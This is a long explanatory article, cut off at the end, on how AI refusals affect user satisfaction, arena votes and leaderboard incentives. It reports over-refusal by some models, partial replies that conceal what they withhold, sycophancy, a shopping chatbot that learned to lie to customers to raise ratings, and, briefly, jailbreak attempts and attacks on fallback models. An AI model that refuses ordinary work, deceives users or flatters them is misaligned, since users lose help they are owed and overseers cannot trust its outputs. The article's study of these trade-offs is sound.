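In the first seven cases, a refusal lowered the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. Of the users who would otherwise have continued, refusals drove away from about a quarter with Vicuna-13B to half with the original GPT-4.

The other six cases show no distinguishable effect, though those users may still have minded the refusals. Hardly anyone in the GPT-4.1 mini sample wrote again even after an answer, so refusals couldn't have lowered that number much. This is also the only case with conversations from mid-2025, so we can't tell from the table whether people have become more tolerant of refusals since the first GPT-4.

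GPT-3.5-turbo's users seem to have been unusually persistent. After a refusal, 41% of their next messages were empty, which made the model try again, and it often produced the content it had just refused. When Kireyev matched only conversations from different users, the increase fell from 7.0 points to 1.9 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

Writing again after a refusal is therefore a poor sign of satisfaction. Across the 13 cases, 58% of these non-empty messages repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20% tried a jailbreak or similar pressure. Complaints made up 8%, compared with 1% after an answer. Leaving is also ambiguous, because a user with a good answer may have no reason to stay, while one who leaves after a refusal may open a new conversation and paste in the same prompt. Many WildChat users resubmitted prompts, so some who "left" had probably not given up on the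 model.

Still, the losses show that refusals put people off even when they see no rival answer. We can't easily tell how much a rival answer adds to the effect, because votes and further messages measure different things. In Pasch's arena data, the win rate for ethical refusals was more than three quarters lower than for normal answers, a steeper relative drop than any in Kireyev's table. We would expect this if voters can simply pick the other answer while chat users have to rephrase or leave.

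### What could be wrong with these estimates

Kireyev's method assumes that a prompt's meaning and moderation score capture everything that affects both the refusal and the user's next step. But a jailbreak might contain a cue that affects the model but isn't reflected in either measure, and people who write jailbreaks may be unusually persistent. Kireyev calculated how strong such a hidden influence would have to be to overturn the matched comparisons. In six of the 13 cases, it would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal. Two of those six show no clear loss in the main results, so only four of the seven clear losses are this robust.

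This method also requires that a model sometimes refuse and sometimes answer similar prompts, so the models that refuse most are the hardest to study. Llama 2 13B Chat refused 68% of the risky prompts. Its refusals were so predictable that its estimated loss of 24.5 points could be anywhere from 13 to 36. Kireyev left it out of the main results, along with five cases that had too few refusals.

The results also depend on which language model labeled the refusals. The two models used agreed on 89% of the replies that both labeled. When Kireyev used only the second model's labels, the loss for Vicuna-13B shrank to 1.8 points and was no longer clear, while Llama-13B, which has no safety training, went from no effect to a loss of 2.4 points. His suggestion that users react mainly to refusals from safety-trained models therefore rests on weak evidence. The losses for the three GPT-4 versions shrank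 somewhat but remained clear.

Finally, both sites attracted enthusiasts and people testing models, as the arena does. Kireyev warns against applying his numbers to consumer products.

### A false answer or no answer?

In an experiment published in September 2026, participants rated AI replies without a rival answer to compare, and the researchers chose which replies they saw. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, recruited 599 US adults online. Each read 18 factual questions with AI replies and rated every reply from 1 (not at all satisfied) to 5 (completely satisfied). Some replies were correct and some were hallucinations, meaning plausible but false answers. Depending on the group, zero, two or four of the 18 were refusals.

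People rated correct answers highest, then hallucinated (false) answers, then refusals. In the group without refusals, the average rating was 3.38. Correct answers scored about 0.75 points higher than false ones, so false answers averaged roughly 3.0. Unexplained refusals averaged just over 1.2, close to the bottom of the scale.

Some participants saw refusals with a short reason, either that the AI had found too little information or that its information conflicted. When refusals were rare (two in 18), giving a reason raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91, which was still about a point below satisfaction with a false answer. But with four refusals, the increase from 1.24 to 1.41 could have been chance.

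Nahar and colleagues stress that participants preferred hallucinations even though they recognized them as less accurate, but the difference participants saw was modest. The average accuracy rating was 3.5 out of 5, and correct answers scored about 0.8 points higher than false ones, which puts false answers at about 3.1. Most participants probably thought a typical false answer was partly right, so the result doesn't show that people want answers they know to be wrong. It does support LMSYS's 2023 guess that casual users punish abstaining more than subtle errors.

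The refusals had less effect on how people judged the system as a whole. Ratings of its competence, usefulness and trustworthiness did not differ clearly between the groups, except that people who strongly disliked uncertainty preferred the system that never refused. Arena rankings do not include an overall judgment of this kind.

Occasional refusals also didn't make people trust a system's answers more. People had no reason to, since half of the answers given in every group were false. A model that refuses when it is unsure should make fewer errors in the answers it gives, and users might come to value that. The experiment couldn't test this because its refusals replaced correct and false answers equally.

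All of these were technical refusals of harmless questions that the researchers had chosen. People might find an ethical refusal of something they wanted more annoying, or they might think it justified.

### What people say about refusals

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) reports a survey from late 2025 that asked people to name the most frustrating limitation of AI chat models. The two most common complaints among the 170 replies were hallucinations (38 replies, 22%) and what the researchers call censorship (26 replies, 15%), which covers needless refusals and blocked creative writing. The respondents came mainly from technology forums and professional networks, and most used AI daily, so they resemble arena visitors more than they resemble the general public. The researchers sorted the replies themselves, without an independent check.

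These users complained more about false answers than about refusals, while participants in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues rated false answers higher. The two findings are compatible because the participants rated each reply immediately and had nothing at stake, whereas daily users sometimes discover an invented citation after relying on it. Arena visitors also vote right away, so their votes probably leave out much of this later regret.

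The general public wants more restrictions than arena votes suggest. In April 2026, YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a poll of 1,082 US adult citizens, asked what publicly available AI tools should be allowed to do. Large majorities opposed letting them give instructions for making illegal drugs (86%) or weapons (76%), or produce hate speech against protected groups (85%). A smaller majority (54%) opposed letting them give medical information even when it stops short of a definitive diagnosis or treatment plan, and 27% would allow it, so a model that followed the majority would refuse many ordinary health questions.

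Yet 30% of respondents in the same poll had used AI for health advice. This is not necessarily a contradiction, because another 42% said they would never consider it, and much of the opposition may come from them. Almost a third of respondents never use AI. The poll also asked what should be "allowed", and someone who favors a rule may still be annoyed when a model applies it to them.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, come closer to comparing the two attitudes in the same people. They gave 480 participants prepared questions, asked them to imagine an innocent or malicious motive for each, and had them rate the replies. Afterward, they asked which kinds of request chatbots should refuse. Participants rated full answers highest whatever the motive. The regression results suggest that motive still matters, although the researchers conclude that it hardly does. On a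 seven-point scale of ethical appropriateness, a flat refusal scored about 3.1 points below a full answer when the motive was innocent, but only 1.7 points below when it was malicious. A malicious motive raised the ratings of flat refusals and lowered those of full answers, and these effects largely cancel out in the overall average.

People make some allowance for a refusal when they know the purpose of the question is bad, though in this experiment not enough to prefer it. The questions were also mild. For example, a participant might have imagined asking how vaccines work in order to write a misleading speech against them. Refusing to answer that prevents very little harm, because the information is easy to find. The same people might well have preferred a refusal if the question had been how to build a bomb.

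The difference in requests also explains part of the gap between polls and arena votes. Pollsters ask about weapons and drugs, while most of the refused prompts in Pasch's data were not flagged as harmful. But refusals did badly even on flagged prompts, so the difference in requests can't explain the whole gap. Arena voters also judge replies to their own requests, whereas someone answering a poll about weapons instructions is mostly thinking about what strangers would do with them.

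## Can a model decline a request without losing the vote?

A model can lose fewer votes over its safeguards, but it probably can't avoid losing some. Long refusals that address the request lose slightly less often than stock refusals. Giving only the harmless part of an answer works much better, at least in experiments outside the arena. A developer can also pass the request to a weaker model, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5, so that the user gets an answer instead of a refusal.

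### Longer and more specific refusals

To find out whether voters prefer more detailed refusals, Pasch ran a separate regression on the 2,655 ethical refusals in his arena data. He measured each refusal's length and its similarity in meaning to the prompt, which is usually low for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." Ethical refusals won 9.0 percentage points more often for each standard deviation of extra length and 1.6 points more often for each standard deviation of extra similarity. Technical refusals won 2.5 points more often for each standard deviation of extra similarity, while length had no clear effect.

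Nine points is large relative to the 8% of battles that ethical refusals win, but it corresponds to one standard deviation of length, which is probably a huge difference for refusals. Pasch seems to have standardized length across all answers, and ordinary answers vary in length far more than refusals do. His standard errors are consistent with this, since the standard error for the refusal's own length is about five times that for the opponent's length (0.029 against 0.006), as we would expect if refusals varied about a fifth as much. If so, the typical difference in length between two refusals corresponds to only about 2 points.

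Even a full standard deviation would recover only part of the loss. It adds 9.0 points of wins but removes 2.7 points of ties, so the expected score rises by

0.090 − ½ × 0.027 ≈ 0.08

An ethical refusal lowers the expected score by about 0.35, more than four times as much.

Some of the apparent effect of wording may have other causes. Any ordinary answers that Pasch's classifier mislabeled as refusals were probably longer, closer to the prompt and more likely to win. Some refusals also offered an alternative, and voters may have rewarded the alternative rather than the extra words. Pasch sensibly advises developers to avoid formulaic refusals and to add reasons or alternatives, but his two measures can't show which of these additions helps.

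### Five replies to the same question

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, their experiment with imagined innocent and malicious motives, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4o write five kinds of reply to each question. The US participants each rated eight replies, four of them full answers and one of each other kind, for 3,840 ratings in total. One group got full answers when the motive was innocent and the other kinds when it was malicious. The second group got the reverse.

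The table shows how far each kind of reply scored from a full answer on a seven-point scale.

| Kind of reply | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | −3.45 | −2.36 | −2.63 | +2.85 |
| Refusal with a reason | −2.68 | −1.45 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Refusal with related information instead | −2.74 | −1.71 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| Partial compliance (general information without usable detail) | −1.41 | −0.62 | −0.94 | +1.11 |

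Giving a reason for refusing recovered less than a quarter of the satisfaction lost to a flat refusal, while partial compliance recovered almost 60%. However, partial compliance wouldn't count as a refusal in the arena studies.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that developers should work on how a model declines rather than on detecting the user's intent. They base this on effect sizes, which range from 0 (a factor explains none of the variation in ratings) to 1 (it explains all of it). For ratings of ethical appropriateness, the effect size was 0.219 for the kind of reply and 0.0004 for the user's motive. The second figure understates the role of motive, because motive affects ratings of refusals and full answers in opposite directions and the two effects largely cancel out.

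Motive mattered less when the model partially complied. In the regression, partial compliance scored about 0.7 points below a full answer on appropriateness when the motive was innocent and 0.6 points below when it was malicious, whereas the gap for a flat refusal shrank from 3.1 points to 1.7. That consistency is useful when a model can't tell who is asking. For example, when the question was how to recover deleted messages from a phone, a general answer was almost equally acceptable to participants who imagined helping a relative and those who imagined exposing someone else's private conversations.

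However, these partial replies were deliberately vague and didn't disclose that anything was missing. The researchers write of an "illusion of compliance". Participants rated these replies at least as transparent as refusals that gave a reason, so many probably didn't notice that the model was withholding something. A reply that disclosed what it left out might have scored lower, but the experiment didn't include one. Partial help may also work less well outside these mild questions, since a general answer about how to get into a particular phone may be useless.

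Models rarely choose partial compliance on their own. When Zheng and colleagues put similar questions to nine models, it was less common than the other ways of declining. They then tested six reward models, which score answers so that developers can train a chat model to produce higher-scoring ones. The reward models often ranked partial compliance last, and several ranked flat refusals first when the motive was malicious. A developer who relies on such scores would train the model to avoid the kind of refusal that people mind least. Pasch's model judges also rated ethical refusals more favorably than human voters did.

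Newer models still mostly refuse harmful requests outright. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models complied fully 17% of the time and partly 4% of the time. Their refusals were mostly explicit and gave ethical reasons, often presenting the request as wrong. The models softened refusals mainly by suggesting or providing a safer alternative, and less by showing concern for the user's feelings. Li and colleagues worry that such moral judgment can shame or provoke people on sensitive subjects, but they did not measure how users react. Moral comment is also easier to defend on prompts chosen for being harmful than on the borderline requests that lead to most arena refusals.

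### Training a model to give partial help

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give partial help when it can't safely answer a request in full. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. OpenAI had trained earlier models to either answer a request or refuse it, which made them sensitive to wording. Its o3 model gave full specifications when a user asked, in dry technical language, for the battery, wiring and current needed to set off a pyrotechnic charge from 25 meters away. It refused to give much the same information when the request began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance".

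The newer method judges the answer instead of the request. The model first learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a "safe-completion" that stays general, and a refusal with a brief reason and alternatives. It then practices on safety-related prompts, and two reward models score each attempt:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Helpfulness can come from doing the task or from offering good alternatives and a well-explained refusal. Safety is 1 if the answer follows OpenAI's content policy, 0 if it clearly or severely breaks it, and somewhere between for borderline cases. With invented scores, three answers to the pyrotechnics question might compare like this:

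| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact specifications | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Safety standards and where to find the manufacturer's data | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Training that rewards a model only for refusing correctly would give the second and third answers the same score. Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores instead rewards the model for finding the most useful answer that is still safe, but it also lets helpfulness make up for a mild violation. An answer with helpfulness 1.0 and safety 0.7 would score 0.7 and beat the fully safe answer in the table.

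Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, which differ in many other ways. AI graders scored answers to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. In the controlled pair, the new training made answers to ambiguous requests safer and left safety about the same for clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. Helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious requests and by less for the other two types.

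These helpfulness scores can't predict votes, because the graders scored only safe answers. If o3 gave the full pyrotechnic specifications, that answer was not scored, even though an arena voter might have preferred it.

A test with human reviewers is closer to an arena. Three to five people compared each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, without knowing which model wrote which. In the controlled pair, they found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one in 30%; the rest were ties. Counting each tie as half a win, the new version scored 61.5%, equivalent to a lead of about 81 rating points on these prompts. If one in twenty arena prompts were of this kind, its overall rating would be only about 4 points higher.

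Arena visitors might also value partial help less than these reviewers did, since the reviewers had not written the prompts and did not need the answers. No published arena data show how safe-completions do against refusals or full answers.

### Is partial help as safe as a refusal?

In OpenAI's tests, the new version was on average at least as safe as the old one. Human reviewers, who didn't see the company's policy, judged 90% of the new version's answers safe in the controlled pair, compared with 87% of the old version's. The share they called clearly unsafe fell by a third. Yuan and colleagues also had an AI grader rate how harmful the unsafe answers were. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, it rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as posing a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

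In the controlled pair, however, the new version was slightly less safe than the old one on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. The researchers think the additional failures were probably minor. We would expect this kind of failure from multiplying the two scores, since a very helpful answer can get a good reward despite a slight violation, but the researchers didn't test that explanation. A model that always refuses such requests can't make this mistake. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a more cautious approach that keeps the decision to refuse and steers only the rest of the response toward an explanation and constructive alternatives.

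The good results also depend on the separate safety score. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people were 1.4 points more satisfied with a full answer than with a partial one. Votes alone would therefore rank partial help above a refusal, but they would rank a full answer above both, even when it was dangerous. Both studies rated one reply at a time, so neither shows how easily a persistent user could get the missing details through follow-up questions.

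### Passing the request to another model

With fallback, the developer tries to avoid a refusal by having another model answer. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer queries on some topics. Automatic classifiers pick out these queries. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to be cautious and expected them to catch some harmless requests. They intervened in less than 5% of sessions on average.

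*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reports that when Fable 5 did not answer a request in Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answered automatically. Software that connected directly to Fable 5 got a refusal unless its developer had turned on this fallback. Evaluators therefore had to decide whether to count Opus 4.8's answers as Fable 5's.

The testing company Vals AI published scores both ways. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when Opus 4.8's answers counted. When every refusal counted as a failure, it scored 55.56% and ranked 94th, so Opus 4.8 correctly answered nearly 38% of the questions. On Vals AI's overall index, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, presumably because the classifiers caught far fewer of those tasks.

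An arena rating should behave more like the overall index. Suppose the classifiers catch 5% of arena prompts, and the fallback model is 100 rating points weaker than Fable 5. Against an opponent equal to Fable 5, the fallback answer has an expected score of 0.36 instead of 0.50. Fable 5's average then falls by

0.05 × 0.14 = 0.007

or about 5 rating points. If Fable 5 refused the same prompts, it would lose about 12. The 100 points are a guess based on Arena's coding leaderboard, where Fable 5 scored 1,665 on June 11, 98 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.7, as Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, recorded. If Opus 4.8 was closer to Fable 5 than that, fallback lowered the rating even less. It would lower it more if Opus 4.8 also refused some of the requests, or in a category with many biology or security questions.

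Arena's records don't make clear how much the rating moved. An export ban had taken Fable 5 off the market, and when it returned in July, many users thought it had become less capable. According to the blogger paddo's *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026), an outside tester found that the model hadn't changed, but that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. On July 12, Arena recalculated Fable 5's scores for coding, images, documents and search using only votes cast since July 1. The changelog entry doesn't give a reason or the scores before and after, and it doesn't mention the text leaderboard. Arena's published dated rankings could show how far each score moved, though new opponents and a different mix of prompts would also have affected the scores.

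The changelog through late October also contains no rule for fallback answers. It doesn't record whether Arena turned fallback on, so visitors whose prompts triggered a classifier may have seen either a refusal or an answer from Opus 4.8. Arena's leaderboard policy, updated in April (Arena, 2026), lets a developer choose a public model's system prompt, but it predates Fable 5.

### Whose answer did the voter rate?

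If fallback is on, the rating applies to the combination of Fable 5, the classifiers and the fallback model. That is useful to people choosing a product, because they will get the whole combination, but it is a poorer measure of Fable 5 itself. The rating also can't show whether voters accept the safeguard, since a visitor who votes for Opus 4.8's answer to a biology question may never learn that Anthropic's safeguard kept Fable 5 from answering.

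The product can also change while its name stays the same. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that a retrained classifier had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. By then, requests the classifier caught were going to the newer Claude Opus 5. Votes for "claude-fable-5" from July and from late August therefore apply to somewhat different products, but Arena's changelog records no second recalculation.

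Clearly labeling scores that include a fallback model's answers would help. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, gave Fable 5 a score of 64.9 on its index in June and stated that this included Opus 4.8 as the fallback. An arena could also record which model wrote each answer and publish two ratings, one for the product and one for the battles in which Fable 5 answered. The second would leave out the prompts that triggered the safeguard, so it wouldn't rate Fable 5 on all prompts either.

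Falling back to a weaker model makes a dangerous request safer only if that model gives less dangerous help. Anthropic argues that this holds in biology, because Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 and can't help a malicious user as much. The argument is weaker where causing harm takes little skill. If someone wants a convincing email to trick a colleague out of a password, a somewhat less capable model can write it about as well, so the protection depends on whether that model refuses.

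A weaker model may also be easier to attack. In Anthropic's attack tests of the next version, Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model, paddo reports. The safeguards also lowered performance on harmless work. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer restrictions, because the cybersecurity classifiers intervened in tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

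## Why do votes miss harm to people other than the voter?

Safeguards such as Fable 5's classifiers exist largely to protect people who never see the model's answer, like the colleague who would receive the phishing email. Arena votes don't reflect harm to these people, because the voter benefits from the answer while someone else is harmed. Collecting more votes doesn't help, since every new voter is in the same position. Developers had the same problem when they trained models on human preferences, so they collected judgments about harm separately.

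### When every voter prefers the worse answer

Let u be an answer's benefit to the voter and h the harm it does to others. Its social value is u − h, but its value in the voter's eyes is

u − c × h

where c is how much the voter cares about harm to others. A voter with c = 0 ignores that harm, and one with c = 1 gives it the same weight as their own benefit.

Suppose 100 visitors each ask how to get into a flatmate's locked phone. Instructions benefit the visitor by 1 unit and harm the flatmate by 5, while a refusal affects neither. If c is 0.1, each visitor values the instructions at 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so all 100 vote for them. Yet each set of instructions has a social value of 1 − 5 = −4, so together they leave people 400 units worse off than refusals would have. Visitors would vote for refusals only if c were above 0.2.

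Now take two models that are equally good on 95% of prompts. On the other 5%, one gives instructions like these and the other refuses. Leaving out ties, the permissive model wins

0.95 × 50% + 0.05 × 100% = 52.5%

of their battles. After 1,000 battles, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so the lead could still be chance. After 100,000, it is about 0.3 points, and the more harmful model is almost certainly ahead. Extra votes remove random error, but this error is the same in every vote.

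Economists call a harm that falls on outsiders an externality. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) applies the idea to AI by separating direct alignment, whether a system does what its operator wants, from social alignment, which also counts the effects on everyone else. An arena vote comes much closer to measuring direct alignment than social alignment.

### Harm that even a considerate voter can miss

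An answer can harm other people even when the request isn't dangerous. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 participants discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Some used a sycophantic version that affirmed what they had done. Afterward, they were 10% less willing than the other participants to make amends, for example by apologizing, but they rated the quality of the answers 9% higher. The sycophantic chatbot also mentioned the other person in the conflict less often.

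The other person in the conflict had no part in the rating. The study measured only intentions, and some participants may have been right not to apologize. But in a second experiment, which used written conflicts where outsiders had blamed the user, willingness to make amends fell by 28%.

A voter who cared about others as much as themselves would still miss harm that comes after the vote. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping chatbots on customer ratings. When customers rated the chat as soon as it ended, a chatbot learned to tell a customer who needed 8K resolution that televisions had it when they didn't. Satisfaction rose during training, while the real value of the purchases fell until customers would have been better off buying nothing. When customers rated the chat after learning what they had bought, satisfaction and real value both rose. A language model simulated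 the customers in the main experiments, but a study with human participants also favored the later ratings. Arena visitors, like the customers who rated right after the chat, vote before they have acted on an answer.

Some harm is visible at the time of the vote, but the voter doesn't recognize it. Anthropic researchers told paid crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but the workers still often preferred answers containing dead links, which they could have caught with one click (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). A wrong drug dose or a misread law is much harder to catch.

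Votes also miss rare but severe harm, because every vote counts the same. *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting* (Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang, 2023) gives the example of 100 voters who split evenly between two options. Half would gain 1 unit from their choice, and the other half would gain 100 from theirs. The vote is a tie, although one option is worth 100 times as much as the other.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) show in *Who's in Charge?* how rare such cases can be. They searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that users might come away with false beliefs, hand over their moral judgments or act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Suppose this problem arose in one in 1,000 battles between two otherwise equal models, and one model always avoided it while the other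 never did. If voters always noticed, the safer model would win 50.05% of the battles, a lead of about a third of a rating point.

Real users may not reward the safer model. Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 interactions that users rated, and those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind got a thumbs-up more often than average. Most of the risk was to the users, some of whom later regretted sending messages that Claude wrote for them. But Claude also sometimes declared people in a user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic", and those people could not rate the conversation. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, because they could rarely see what happened afterward.

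### Concerned voters, bystanders and harmless prompts

Some evidence suggests that voters do care about other people. Pasch found higher win rates for refusals of illicit and hateful requests, and in the experiment with imagined motives, a malicious motive made participants judge a flat refusal less harshly. So c is probably above zero for many voters, but it is usually too low to change the result, since refusals lost in both studies. It may be lower still among people who make harmful requests in earnest, since they have already decided to go ahead.

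Flanigan and colleagues model this concern formally. A voter with public spirit γ values an option at

(1 − γ) × own benefit + γ × average benefit to all voters

They prove that if every voter has even a little public spirit, several voting rules can no longer choose options that are arbitrarily bad for the voters as a group. However, the average includes only voters, so public spirit does not protect anyone else. In the phone example, every visitor gains 1 unit from the instructions, so the average is also 1, and even a visitor with γ = 1 votes for the instructions. If the average also included one flatmate per visitor, it would be (1 − 5) / 2 = −2, and visitors with γ above one third would prefer a refusal.

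Another reply is that bystanders could vote instead. Cheng and colleagues took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute, all of them posts where the community had blamed the writer. On average, 11 AI models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases. Outsiders evidently see faults that a model advising the user overlooks. The 51% doesn't measure how often models and outsiders disagree in general, though, because the researchers left out posts where the community hadn't blamed the writer.

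Bystanders don't always prioritize avoiding harm either. Participants in the experiment with imagined motives didn't need the answers themselves, yet they preferred full answers even when the motive was malicious. A jury would probably do best when the text makes the harm to someone else obvious. It would be no better than the visitor at foreseeing later harm or spotting a hidden error, and it would know less about whether the phone belonged to the visitor.

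Most prompts harm nobody, and votes can be a good guide to usefulness on those. In the earlier example, the permissive model does a net 20 units of harm per 100 prompts (5 prompts × 4 units). It would still be better overall if its answers to the other 95 prompts were each worth at least 0.21 units more than its rival's. But if each harmful answer did 500 units of harm to the victim instead of 5, those other answers would each need to be worth about 26 units more. Which model is better therefore depends on the size of the harm, and votes contain almost no information about that.

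The share of prompts that moderation software flags also understates the share whose answers can affect someone other than the voter. For example, few filters would flag a request for advice about a quarrel with a friend, though the answer can affect the friend.

### Separate judgments in training

Developers commonly train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learns to predict people's choices between pairs of answers. If people choose the answer that helps them most, the chat model learns to ignore harm to others.

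Bai and colleagues therefore collected two kinds of comparison. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked for help with a task and chose the more helpful and honest answer. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke harmful behavior, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and marked the *more harmful* answer. The first round produced 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. The people making the harmful requests still judged the answers, but the researchers had told them to judge harm instead of their own satisfaction.

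The two sets of judgments conflicted so much that a reward model trained on only one did worse than chance on the other. A model trained only on judgments of helpfulness tended to prefer the more harmful answer. Training on both sets worked much better, especially for large models.

Because crowdworkers picked the worse answer, the model learned what to avoid but not how to respond well to a harmful request. A reply such as "I can't answer that" was enough for a very good harmlessness score. Bai and colleagues wanted the model to explain its objection and perhaps talk the user out of the plan, and they proposed asking crowdworkers for the best answer in future.

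Meta went further and trained two separate reward models, as *Llama 2* (2023) describes. Its reasoning was that detailed instructions for making a bomb can be helpful and unsafe at once, which makes it hard for one model to score both qualities well. Meta combined the two scores with a simple rule:

- If the prompt carries a tag for safety risk, or the answer's safety score is below 0.15, use the safety score.
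- Otherwise, use the helpfulness score.

Under this rule, helpfulness can't make up for an answer being unsafe, whereas under OpenAI's later method of multiplying the two scores, it partly can. However, the 0.15 cutoff caught only 55% of unsafe answers. Meta also excluded from its safety data any comparison in which an annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, so those preferences couldn't count against safety. Llama 2 Chat still became known for over-refusal, so judging harm separately doesn't guarantee a good balance between helpfulness and safety.

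Later projects kept the separation. In *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), training on separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness produced safer models than training on a single preference. Although *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) aimed to learn from users' own reactions, its safety reward model still relied on expert annotators.

### What one model learns from mixed preferences

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what happens when a developer pools different kinds of judgment in one reward model. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data, such as who made the choice or whether that person was judging helpfulness or harm.

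They prove that standard preference training, which uses the Bradley–Terry model, then ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here means

Borda count of an answer = its average chance of beating each other answer

This can differ from the ranking by average benefit. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college-advice chatbot learns from its users whether to mention Pell Grants, US government aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are well off and lose 1 unit by reading about the grants, while the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning the grants brings an average benefit of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units, but 80% of the votes go against it. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data.

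They then trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and tested them on jailbreak prompts, each paired with one safe and one harmful answer.

| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Matched people's choice of the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
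| Both combined, cautious scoring | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The combined model preferred the harmful answer in a quarter of cases, because a very helpful answer could score well despite the harm. In the last row, the reward model estimated a range of scores for each answer and ranked answers by the low end of that range. This penalized answers that were good by one standard and bad by the other, and nearly halved the harmful choices with little loss of accuracy. The prompts were designed to defeat safeguards, so the rates would probably be lower on everyday requests.

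Arena ratings also come from a Bradley–Terry model fitted to votes with hidden context, such as whether the phone belongs to the visitor. The low-income students in the example cast at least 20% of the votes, but the flatmate casts none, so no statistical method can recover the flatmate's preference from the votes.

### People who are affected but do not vote

Whose preferences should count is a central question in social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of training on preferences is in effect a collective decision rule, even if its designers never thought of it as one.

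Under the assumptions in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026), training on pooled preferences affects people's welfare, on average, as if the model answered each question by picking a random person who had judged it and following that person's choice. People outside the pool, such as the flatmate, have no weight.

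Wojtowicz and colleagues also show how to maximize total welfare while guaranteeing that nobody's welfare falls below a chosen floor. Their method gives extra weight only to people who would otherwise fall below it. They tested it on 2,387 people's preferences about chatbot answers. Standard preference training left some of these people worse off than choosing answers at random would have. The floor kept losses within the chosen limit, but average welfare fell as the limit became stricter.

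A floor could in principle protect the flatmate, but the method needs an estimate of each protected person's preferences. The researchers based these estimates on each person's own choices, so someone would have to collect choices from people like the flatmate. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should ideally consider the preferences of everyone an AI system affects. Where that isn't feasible, it suggests consulting a representative sample, chosen like a citizens' assembly, or elected delegates. Small children and animals might need others to speak for them.

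A representative sample would include many people who share a flat, and they could say whether a chatbot should help someone read a flatmate's messages. Such a sample would work less well for harm that few people can foresee or recognize, such as a subtle error in medical advice, because people would need experts to explain the risk.

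## Do leaderboards push developers to make models refuse less?

Arena rankings probably give developers a reason to make their models refuse less, but nobody has shown that a developer cut refusals to climb the leaderboard. The rankings could make models less safe only if developers care about their rank, refusals lower it, and developers respond by removing useful refusals as well as needless ones.

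Good evidence shows that developers care about rank and that refusals lose votes. Much less is known about how developers respond, because the best documented case of tuning a model for the arena doesn't clearly involve refusals. Experiments show that training a model on arena votes can make it favor harmful answers, but released models still refuse most plainly harmful requests.

### Do developers care about their rank?

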